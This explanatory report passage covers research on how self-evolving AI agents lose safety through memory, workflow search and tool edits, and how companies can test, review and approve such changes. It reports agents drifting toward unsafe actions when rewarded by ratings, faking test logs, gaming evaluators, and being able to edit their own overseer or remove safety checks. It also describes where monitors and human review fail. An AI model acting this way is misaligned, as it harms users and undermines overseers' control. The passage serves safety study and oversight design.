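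An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote forty cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a query with a record of past interactions, in the format used by an agent system called AgentNet. In one customer-service case, the record showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time, while explaining the policy had satisfied them 2% of the time. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, the agent refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing to a user who had been shot in the chest, because users had given low ratings to advice to go to a hospital.

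None of the seven models behaved unsafely without a memory. With a memory, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases in one run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. These results measure how strongly a misleading record can influence a model, but not how often a real agent would build up such a record. The prompts also encouraged unsafe behaviour, for example by defining a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90.

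### A sudden collapse

In a separate simulation, the record developed on its own as a customer-service agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at the round 60 test. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with high ratings.

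This kind of failure can reinforce itself. The first refund enters the memory as a success, which makes a refund look like the better choice next time. If the second refund also gets a high rating, the memory holds two successes. A single memory can affect every later job for which the agent retrieves it, whereas each step of retraining changes a model a little.

The simulation shows that a sudden collapse is possible, but one run with ten queries per test is too little evidence to judge how often it happens or what usually triggers it. The feedback may also have been artificial. Under the instructions Shao and colleagues publish for the simulated rater, a salesperson gets a high score only for lying about a product, though it is unclear whether the refund simulation used the same instructions.

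### A workflow that picks the fuller answer

AFlow started with a workflow that generated one answer from a model. After 20 rounds of optimisation on HumanEval, the best workflow generated three independent answers and used an ensemble step to choose among them. This is a sensible way to write better code, and nothing about the design looks dangerous.

With malicious requests, however, the ensemble step tended to choose the more detailed answer, and refusals usually contain the least detail. In one example, it chose working code for connecting to an attacker's server over an attempt that only printed a message simulating the connection.

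Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. The original workflow refused 36.3% of requests. If three attempts refused independently at that rate, and the ensemble step always chose an answer with code when it had one, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

The measured rate was 5.6%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, it shows how a workflow can remove most refusals without making the model less likely to refuse on each attempt.

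Shao and colleagues also gave the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, an AgentNet memory. Refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. They conclude that the model was more vulnerable to workflow changes. Attack success did rise more with the new workflow (28.7 points, against 21.9 with memory), but refusals fell by more points with memory. Before any evolution, the model refused 36.3% of requests in the workflow setup and 46.3% in the memory setup, so a safety baseline applies to a whole configuration, not just to a model.

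### Results on newer models

The original study used models from 2025 or earlier, one workflow method and memory cases written by hand. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory test on eleven newer models, with forty cases in the same four fields. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses for four of them:

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
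|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20% | 80% |

With memory, the other seven models' rates of unsafe responses rose from between 10% and 20% to between 65% and 77.5%. Newer models are therefore not generally safer in this test, though one resisted it completely. Almost all the unsafe responses without memory came from the sales cases, whereas the 2025 study found none in any field, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The second study is also not an independent replication, because it shared several researchers, the memory system and the judge model with the first.

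More reassuringly, Liu and colleagues also found that agents may not become less safe when they change their own configurations while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

In independent experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three safety benchmarks before and after the agents gathered harmless experience. The rate of harmful actions rose in all 21 comparisons. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate in the household tests rose from 30.1% to 39.0%, so memory may still make it less safe despite its perfect result in the forty memory cases.

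The most recent evidence comes from *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tested personal assistants running on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each assistant handled ordinary requests about a fictional user's emails, finances and health records, and could update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then blocked further updates and gave new tasks to both the assistant and a copy that had never evolved. The evolved assistants completed more of the tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7% for the copies), but they failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies had no safety failures.

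That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the evolved assistant failed and the copy did not. Across all the tasks the search tried, the evolved assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%), so many failures had nothing to do with evolution. Even these figures may overstate the harm from evolution, since the search favoured tasks that would reveal it.

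The saved updates often show what went wrong. In some cases, an assistant learned something useful in one job and saved it as a rule for "always" or "all future" tasks, and the new rule then took priority over an older safety instruction. In others, a memory update kept a fact but lost the context in which it applied. Failures were most common when the assistants could change their tools.

### What the remedies recovered

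Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each type of change:

| Remedy | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training on 1,000 examples | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Telling the agent that memories are references, not rules | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
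| The same instruction | Unsafe responses in the forty memory cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Telling the ensemble step to avoid unsafe answers | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The safety training did best, and the remaining gap of 1.25 points is only five of the 400 requests, which could be chance. But the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model that had lost little safety to begin with.

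The instruction about memories is still worth using because the agent solved just as many SWE-bench tasks with it. But it is not enough on its own, as the agent refused only two-thirds of malicious requests with it. Liu and colleagues also call the effect of prompt-based remedies "highly limited" on the newer models. To fix the workflow, someone must first find the step that causes the harm, and the next search may produce a different workflow.

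Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals in the agent's memory. This largely prevented the increase in harmful actions, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. A company that measures only refusals would miss this drop in completed tasks.

Another approach is to monitor the agent's reasoning without changing the agent. Das and colleagues built a monitor that follows each risk through the agent's written reasoning and checks whether the agent has dealt with it before acting. In a test on Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. Harmful outputs would be rarer in real use. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 96 safe ones. The monitor caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs when the agent could change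 its tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the tool's code is at fault. It also needs access to the full reasoning, which the supplier of Grok 4.3 encrypts.

### A safety test for the coding assistant

No remedy above is reliable enough to replace testing. Before promoting a variant, the company could do the following:

1. **Keep the original.** The team saves the complete configuration that it first approved, including the memory notes and the exact model version, so that it can run the old assistant again.
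2. **Test what the performance score ignores.** Some tests should request malicious code. Others should be ordinary jobs that offer a chance to leak a password or delete files without asking. The set also needs harmless requests that sound risky, to catch an assistant that refuses too much. Published benchmarks can supply some of the material. For example, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists one, SkillMisevo-Bench, that examines what a skill written in one session carries over into a clean one. The search must never see any of these tests.
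3. **Run both versions as programmers would use them.** The variant keeps its accumulated memory during the test. If it does worse than the original, the team repeats the test with the memory emptied. A recovery points to the notes as the cause.
4. **Apply two limits.** The variant must stay within an agreed margin of the original and above a fixed minimum.
5. **Repeat the test after release.** A regular schedule can catch a gradual decline. To catch a sudden one, the company should hold new notes in a queue and test them in batches before the assistant can use them.

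The number of tests determines what a clean result means. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at the 95% confidence level:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

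An assistant that passes all sixty tests could therefore still fail almost one time in twenty. The first row applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect result in the forty memory cases. The formula also assumes that the tests represent the situations the assistant will meet, so passing sixty rewordings of one request for ransomware is little evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

A search also tests many variants, so an unsafe one may pass the safety tests by luck. The company therefore needs to run new safety tests on the variant it intends to release, just as it needs to test that variant's performance on new bugs.

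Whether each variant is compared with its parent or with the original matters as much as the number of tests. Suppose the original assistant refuses 99% of malicious requests, and the company accepts any variant that is no more than one point worse than its parent. If every generation loses half a point, every generation passes, but after 80 generations the assistant refuses only 59% of malicious requests. If the company applies the same margin to a comparison with the original, the third generation fails because it is 1.5 points worse.

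Real measurements are less exact, but the original is still the better comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 99% to 98.5%, the company would need about 6,000 tests of each version. After ten such drops, the total loss is five percentage points, and about 160 tests of each version are enough to detect it. The company would notice the decline later than the third generation, but long before the eightieth.

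The fixed minimum is necessary because the original may be unsafe. AFlow's starting workflow refused barely a third of malicious requests, and a variant that matched it would be no safer. The company will also have to replace old tests and the judge model from time to time, and each time it should retest the saved original, just as it rescores the stored variants when it adds new bugs.

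## Reviewing and approving changes

After a variant passes its performance and safety tests, someone still has to decide whether to put it into use. Tests cover only what their designers thought of. A reviewer may notice something else, but only if they have enough time to read the change.

### When to review

The company can have a person review every edit the search makes, every variant it wants to promote, or only changes that cross a stated limit, such as any edit to the control program. Five runs of the search with 100 variants each produce 500 changes. If one reviewer completes 30 reviews a week, reading all of them takes

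500 / 30 ≈ 17 weeks.

The rate of 30 changes a week is an assumption, and it allows 80 minutes per change in a 40-hour week. The AI company Anthropic says in its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview that its automated monitoring passes about 30 summaries of agent sessions a week to a researcher, which is a similar number for a different job.

| What a person reviews | Changes to read | Time for one reviewer | Main weakness |
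|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 500 | 17 weeks | Most of the work goes into variants that nobody will use |
| Every promotion | 60, if each run has one winner with 12 changes in its lineage | 2 weeks | Nobody looks until the search has finished |
| Changes that cross a limit | 50, if one in ten does | Under 2 weeks | Small changes can add up |

Reviewers who check every edit also cannot keep up with the search. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. If the company's five runs each took that long and ran at the same time, they would produce 250 changes a week, and a single reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each.

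Promotion is the natural point for a full review because the company controls how many promotions happen. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a system built around this idea. It keeps one official version of the agent and produces one release candidate per round, which either becomes the next official version or is discarded.

Some edits, however, such as the coding assistant's memory notes, take effect at once without a promotion step. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two existing coding agents handle such edits differently. Google's Gemini CLI applies automatically extracted memories and skills only after the user approves them, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes memories that users can inspect and edit afterwards. Claude Code's approach interrupts people less, but a bad note can influence several jobs before anyone reads it.

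### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer first needs to see exactly how the proposed version differs from the one in use. Version-control software should generate this comparison, because the agent's own summary may leave something out.

Unlike the final diff, the lineage lists each change in order, along with the attempts that failed. If a search produced nearly the same edit five times and only the fifth passed, the reviewer should know that the first four failed.

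Test results should come from a system that the agent cannot edit, and they should show which examples changed as well as the overall score. *AgentDevel* produces one list of examples that passed before and now fail, and another of examples that failed before and now pass. The first list is more useful to a reviewer because it shows what the change broke. *AgentDevel* draws both lists from training examples, so a company would still need to run the same comparison on held-out tests.

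Reviewers need a separate list of permissions as they stand before and after a change. *Code as Agent Harness* describes an agent meant to improve the conditions under which other agents work. It can propose changing a permission rule or requiring agents to ask a person before running a risky command. Such an agent could presumably also propose removing that requirement, and one altered line in a settings file is easy to miss among several hundred others.

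Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to undo a change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing every addition, modification or deletion of a skill as a commit, with its time and author, so that an operator can restore any earlier state. Someone should test restoring an earlier state before the change is approved. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows one operator and one platform, a trial environment worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in less visible places, including backups and automated recovery.

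### One approval record

Suppose the search produces a variant in which the control program requests three candidate fixes for each bug and the model chooses the best. A reviewer who knows what happened to AFlow would be wary, because a step that picks the fullest answer tends to discard refusals. If the original assistant refuses 99% of malicious requests, and the variant refuses only when all three attempts do, the variant's expected refusal rate is 0.99³, or about 97%. In a test of 300 malicious requests, the original refuses 297 and the variant refuses 291, which matches the estimate. The company allows a loss of one percentage point, or three requests, so the reviewer rejects the change.

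The search then proposes a second version. If the model refuses on its first attempt, the control program accepts the refusal and requests no further candidates. The record for this version might look as follows, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | Control program: 19 lines added, 3 removed. No other file changed. |
| Lineage | Version 8, now in use → three candidates (rejected for lost refusals) → rule for first refusal |
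| Performance | 200 fresh bugs. Only the new version fixes 24, and only version 8 fixes 8. Chance of such a lead if the two are equally good: 0.35%. Limit for the company's third promotion test: 0.42%. |
| What got worse | Five of the eight lost bugs involve changes to a database |
| Safety, compared with the original | 300 fresh malicious requests: original refuses 297, new version 296. 100 harmless requests that sound risky: each wrongly refuses 2. |
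| Permissions | Same before and after, according to a list from the administrator's account |
| Cost per job | Rises from $0.60 to $1.30; budget unchanged |
| Way back | Version 8 saved with its notes and exact model version; an engineer restored it on a test machine |
| Agent's explanation | In a separate file, which the reviewer opened after writing down her own findings |
| Decision | Approved for 5% of new bug reports. A programmer checks every fix and pays special attention to database changes. |
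| Responsible people | The reviewer who approved it, and the manager who can withdraw it |
| Scope | This exact version on this exact model |

The performance limit comes from Wu and colleagues' proposed shrinking error budget, which allows 0.05 / (3 × 4), or about 0.42%, for a third test. The same result would have failed as the fourth test, where the limit is 0.25%.

An approval no longer applies if the supplier replaces the model, even if nobody has changed the control program. The last row is included because people often overlook this.

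### How review could fail inside AI laboratories

A good record does not guarantee a good review. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined how laboratories oversee the coding agents they use internally. One of the four researchers is at the University of Oxford, one is at SaferAI, which models AI risks, and two are independent.

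They had no access to any laboratory. Instead, they put together a generic one from published material, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, risk reports and legislation. They assumed that it already had sensible safeguards, such as monitoring and human code review. Then they applied three methods of safety analysis designed for systems in which accidents can arise from the way parts interact:

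| Method | What it asks | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis | Does every task in the published plan have an owner and a source of feedback? | No named owner for pausing or restricting a model |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis | How could a correct command still fail to keep the system safe? | An order to stop an agent arrives after the damage |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method | Can ordinary variation cause harm when no single part has failed? | Reviewers, monitors and permissions all become laxer together |

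The first method found four tasks without a named owner: keeping access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting models, and reporting incidents. The published documents name someone who may expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have assigned owners internally. This gap is easy to close for the coding assistant, whose approval record names the manager who can withdraw the change.

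Monitoring can also come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a system that reviews agents' sessions after they end, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes. By then, a reviewer may have approved the code and merged it into the shared codebase. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The monitoring still runs after sessions end, so it can still miss the approval decision. A company that promotes one or two variants a month can wait for the monitor's report before approving each one.

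The reviewer's judgement is also open to influence. An agent usually delivers its code with an explanation of what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that reviewers who read the explanation before the code look for confirmation of it instead of judging the code independently, even if they are careful and have plenty of time. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The company could test it by planting faults in a set of changes and showing the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers.

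The agent reads the codebase before each job, and the codebase gradually comes to include its own code, tests and documentation. If the agent tends to leave out time zone handling, the tests it writes probably won't check for it either. Over months, both the agent and its reviewers come to treat those tests as the standard for normal code, and the omission becomes harder to notice. Some tests should therefore come from people or from a different model.

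These are hypotheses about how oversight could fail. The third method is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. It also assumes nobody is trying to defeat the controls, which may not be true of an agent that games its evaluator. Many of the candidate scenarios came from language models, and other analysts might have listed different ones. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the risks, because the necessary data are not public.

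### Inspecting and steering a search with EvoMaestro

If people review changes only at promotion, they see nothing until the search is over. After engineers struggled with a run of 50 programs, Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro, a system that lets a person follow the search and intervene. It evolves programs that solve optimisation problems, but the same kind of display could show variants of an agent.

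The main view is a tree that grows outwards in rings, one for each generation. Each island has its own sector, and colour shows the score. The system marks the best program on each island and flags any program that scores at least 15% higher than its parent. Clicking on a program traces its lineage back to the start. The user can then compare two programs side by side, read the code, or ask a language model to explain it line by line.

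There are four ways to intervene:

- **Suggest** gives the model written advice for changing a chosen program.
- **Merge** combines two programs into a new one.
- **Ban** stops the search from choosing a program as a parent.
- **Pacing** lets the search run freely, pause between generations or produce one program at a time.

In a week-long demonstration, a co-author spent about 16 hours working with the system on routing traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and had the best one keep searching until just before the limit. Its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging that line of work with another program's method gave 45,000, and after more than 200 programs the best score was 45,800. There was no matching run without human steering, so we can't tell from these scores how much his advice contributed.

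Liang and colleagues also asked twelve people to use both EvoMaestro and the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an existing system for evolving programs. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave EvoMaestro an average of 6.20 for how well it helped them understand the search, compared with 4.65 for ShinkaEvolve's interface. On a standard workload questionnaire, where lower is better, the median was 3.08 for EvoMaestro and 4.25 for ShinkaEvolve. Participants felt less frustrated and less rushed with EvoMaestro, but reported about the same effort and success.

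These are the participants' opinions, not a test of whether they understood the programs correctly. Three of the twelve had also taken part in the study that shaped the design. The comparison did not measure whether steering led to better programs, and each tree had only about 50 programs.

EvoMaestro's default rule flags sudden jumps in the score, which would help a safety team catch some cheats. But it wouldn't flag a variant that has stopped asking before it deletes files if the score hasn't changed. Users can change what EvoMaestro flags, so the team could replace the rule with one that responds to safety results.

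EvoMaestro also relies heavily on explanations by language models, and participants rated its chat feature highest. Carlucci and colleagues warn against this kind of help. The two positions are compatible if reviewers use the explanations only to find variants worth reading. When deciding whether to approve a variant, reviewers should start with the code.

### Should a person approve every version?

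*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a new skill pass tests in a sandbox and then stay in a staging library until a human reviewer approves it for production. Fan and colleagues also want a person to confirm an edit to a model's weights before use. The argument for human review is that automatic checks catch only the faults that someone anticipated, while a person can ask why a bug-fixing tool now reads the customer database, even if no test covers that.

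Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check agents' work in time. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic says that people review code before it enters the shared codebases and that a Claude model also checks proposed changes. Human review is therefore possible at this volume, at least formally, but the 80% figure does not measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

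Suppose 10 of the company's 500 changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers find 90% of faults when they spend 80 minutes on a change but only 30% when they spend ten. The 60 changes behind the five winners would then contain 1.2 faults on average. If reviewers skim all 500 changes, about 0.84 of those faults get into use. If they read only the 60 carefully, about 0.12 do. Reading only the 60 lets through one-seventh as many serious faults, and the rest can go unread because faults in discarded variants do not reach anyone.

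The real advantage may be smaller, since a fault that raises the score is more likely to end up in the winning version. Even so, the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Reviewers can approve every version that goes into use if there are only a few releases a month, but they can't approve every edit in a search. The actual disagreement is about agents that change after every job, because each change puts a new version into use.

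A pipeline can approve changes with no person involved. A developer describes one in *It Rewrote Itself* (2026). An agent made two private functions in its own code public and wrote 63 lines of tests for them. A second agent ran all 236 tests, had a language model review the code changes and promoted them. The whole process took 56 seconds. The edit was low-risk, and it was the only one of 17 attempts that succeeded.

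An earlier attempt from the same project is more informative. It passed every test, but the AI reviewer rejected it, partly because it also changed the list of files that version control ignores. The developer considered the rejection a mistake and told the reviewer to disregard such incidental changes in future. That was reasonable, but a harmful change to the list could now pass too. An AI reviewer's instructions are part of the evaluator, so changes to them deserve at least as much scrutiny as changes to the agent. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* found that extra AI reviewers and monitors were useful, but that their output could not count as ground truth.

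Narrower automatic checks are easier to trust. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate agent rejects edits that copy test questions and their answers into the evolving agent's files or add too many examples to the prompt. In *RegenHarness* (2026), which concerns robots, a new version must keep the safety rules, pass a fixed set of regression tests, improve on a measure chosen in advance and receive authorisation. The program that proposes updates has no permission to weaken these conditions.

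*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues that whoever proposes a change should not have the power to approve it. A change to the evaluator or the update procedure must also be approved by an authority that the change cannot alter or replace.

### When small changes add up

One compromise is to let automatic checks approve small changes and send large ones to a person. The choice of limit matters because, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a permissive gate lets stale memories and conflicting skills pile up, while a strict one discards useful changes.

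Whether a change needs a person's approval should depend mainly on which part of the agent it alters and what access that part has. Length is a poor guide, because deleting a single line can disable a check. A rewording of the working advice in the prompt might pass automatically, while any change to a tool's access, however short, goes to a person.

Two changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. For example, one edit might make an AI assistant save the full output of every command in its notes, which helps it debug. A month later, another edit might attach those notes to each bug report so that programmers can see what the assistant tried. If a command prints a password, the password now ends up in the bug report. A reviewer who saw only the second edit might have no reason to think of the first.

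The rules can also weaken gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions accumulate, how staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and how review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all reduce safety margins. Code reviewers do not detect the trend because they judge one change at a time.

Letting small changes pass automatically can still work if a second limit applies to their total. If any change under 50 lines needs no review, forty changes of 20 lines each would add up to 800 lines that no person has read. The company could require a review once the current version differs by 200 lines from the last one a person approved, or after 20 automatic approvals, whichever comes first. The limit on approvals matters because a later change can reverse an earlier one in the code but leave other effects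 in place, such as notes that an intermediate version wrote.

The reviewer reads the combined changes, which are more likely to reveal the password problem. After approval, the count resets to zero, but the safety comparison still uses the original assistant. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends repeating the safety tests after later updates, comparing the results with a recorded baseline, and restoring an earlier version if the tests confirm a decline.

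Random checks help show whether the automatic gate is working. If 5 of the small changes are harmful and a person reads a random 10% of all the small changes, the chance of picking at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That is too low to protect users by itself, but repeated checks can give a rough idea of how many harmful changes get through.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest checking whether review has become laxer by tracking the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, the time from an alert to a response, and the number and age of permission exceptions. If changes per reviewer double in a year and rejections almost disappear, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the changes. The company can find out which by planting faults in some changes and checking whether reviewers catch them.

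### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because a manufacturer may want to retrain a diagnostic program many times after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

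The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published on 18 August 2025 after an earlier version on 4 December 2024, according to National Law Review. It covers medical devices with AI functions, including the device part of some combined products, that go through any of the three main routes to the US market (510(k), De Novo and premarket approval). It is guidance and does not create legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. A separate FDA document, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, would recommend such plans for devices more generally, but it was still a draft in May 2026.

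A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) reports that the December 2024 version recommends a "limited number" of specific changes per plan. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), the assessment must consider the changes individually and cumulatively, and a departure from the plan requires a new submission. The cumulative assessment addresses the weakness of a simple size limit, because a manufacturer cannot justify ten changes one at a time and ignore their combined effect.

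The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes a comparable approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 43(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to such a system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If an unplanned change does neither, the provider has to be able to show this.

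Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which could affect a business that buys an agent and lets it evolve.

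These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The company could write its own plan for the coding assistant, even though the assistant is not a medical device or, in its ordinary use, a high-risk system. The plan might allow the assistant to add up to 100 notes a month and allow the search to reword the working advice in the prompt. It would specify the tests for each batch, the comparison with the original assistant, and the results that would trigger a return to the previous version. The company would test the notes and the new wording separately, then together. A person would review any change outside the plan.

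Such a plan suits changes that people can describe in advance. A search that rewrites the agent's own code is useful largely because it finds changes nobody had thought of. A plan can limit the search and specify tests, but it cannot list the changes in advance the way the FDA recommends, so a person still has to review what the search produces.

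## When agents repair their own tools

Some changes come up in the middle of a job. If the coding assistant's file editor breaks while the assistant is fixing a bug, the assistant must repair the editor, work around it or give up. Repairing the editor is a small programming job of the kind coding agents usually do well, but it is riskier than an ordinary bug fix.

### Why a repair differs from ordinary coding

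A mistake in the file editor affects every later job that uses the editor, including repairs to other tools, while one in the company's product stays in the product, where programmers and customers can notice it.

An agent may also use the repaired tool to check whether the repair worked. Suppose the assistant repairs its code search and then uses it to confirm that no file still calls an old function. If the repaired search skips a folder, it misses any calls there, and the assistant considers the job finished. Checking with a different search program would reveal the mistake.

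Even a standard tool can mislead an agent in this way. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that `sed`, a common command for editing text, returns a success code even when it finds nothing to replace. An agent may then carry on as if it had changed the file. The model has invented nothing here, unlike in the case of the Darwin Gödel Machine's fake test logs.

Safety checks are especially vulnerable to repairs. An agent looking for faults in its tools usually starts with records of failed jobs. A safety check appears in those records only when it has blocked something, and its error message looks much like a crash message. The records rarely show what harm the check has prevented, so the agent can mistake the check for another fault.

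### Fifteen rounds of rewriting tools

The benefits can be large. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent edit its whole Python codebase, including its tools. Over 15 rounds, its success rate on a fixed set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to as much as 53%. The run cost about $7,000, and most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each round starts from the best version so far. That version studies the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and writes it into the code. The new version then attempts all the benchmark tasks and enters the archive, whatever its score. A failed change stays on record as an example of what not to do, but later rounds do not start from it.

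"Best" means the highest utility, which depends on speed and cost as well as the benchmark score:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

A task that runs past 300 seconds stops there and loses half its utility. The table shows some of the rounds:

| Round | SWE-bench tasks | File editing | Finding definitions | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
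| 0 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 130 s | $1.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 129 s | $2.03 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 126 s | $2.03 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 104 s | $1.58 |
| 13 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 113 s | $1.66 |
| 14 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 117 s | $2.20 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 115 s | $1.70 |

The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, the same weakness the Darwin Gödel Machine started with. It soon wrote editing tools that change a range of lines or apply a list of differences. In round 9 it added a tool that analyses the structure of the code, instead of searching its text, to find where a program defines a name. Robeyns and colleagues say this helped with other tasks too, though they suspect the agent was exploiting the benchmark code being mostly in Python.

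The rise from 17% to 53% is too large to be luck, since the standard error for 50 tasks is at most about 7 percentage points. But those same tasks guided the search, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. The time limit also lowered the starting score. Robeyns and colleagues say much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs, which standard SWE-bench scores reflect less. A company whose agent already has a good editor should expect a smaller gain.

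The agent struggled to come up with original ideas, and its first ideas strongly influenced later ones. When it fixated on a poor one, such as caching open files, its later suggestions tended to be worse too. Each bad idea led to a long editing session and then an expensive benchmark run.

The agent improved little in a second experiment, on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model inside it scored 87% and 79% on the two sets alone, while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that components meant to help the model reason had interrupted it.

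The utility formula can also reward removing safety checks. Saving 30 seconds on a task adds 0.25 × 30 / 300 = 0.025 to its utility, as much as raising the benchmark score by five percentage points. If a tool spends 30 seconds scanning each download for malware, the search would strongly favor removing the scan. None of the benchmarks measured safety, though Robeyns and colleagues point out that designers could add tests that do.

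The agent also had an overseer, a separate model that by default checked its progress every 30 seconds and could send it a message or cancel its work. But the agent was allowed to edit the overseer. Two of the four benchmarks, the ones for file editing and finding definitions, were also part of the agent's codebase. An agent with this much access could repair a tool and change both its test and the overseer in a single edit, which the coding assistant's permissions don't allow.

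### Tools made in the middle of a job

Live-SWE-agent makes tools while it works, whereas Robeyns and colleagues' agent changed its tools between rounds of testing. Live-SWE-agent starts with a program of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. The first prompt includes instructions for writing a tool, which is a script the agent can run, and a note that a tool need not be useful beyond the current problem. After every step, the agent gets another message with instructions to review its work and decide whether a new or revised tool would help. Xia and colleagues found that the agent needed this reminder to make useful, specific tools.

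In one case, the agent wrote an editor that prints a warning if it cannot find the text to replace, which avoids the problem with `sed`. In another, the agent wrote a program to display library catalogue records stored in MARC, a format that people cannot easily read. Nobody could have predicted that the job would need such a program, which is a good argument for letting agents make tools as they go.

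Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with mini-SWE-agent, the basic program it builds on, on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Basic program | With self-made tools | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
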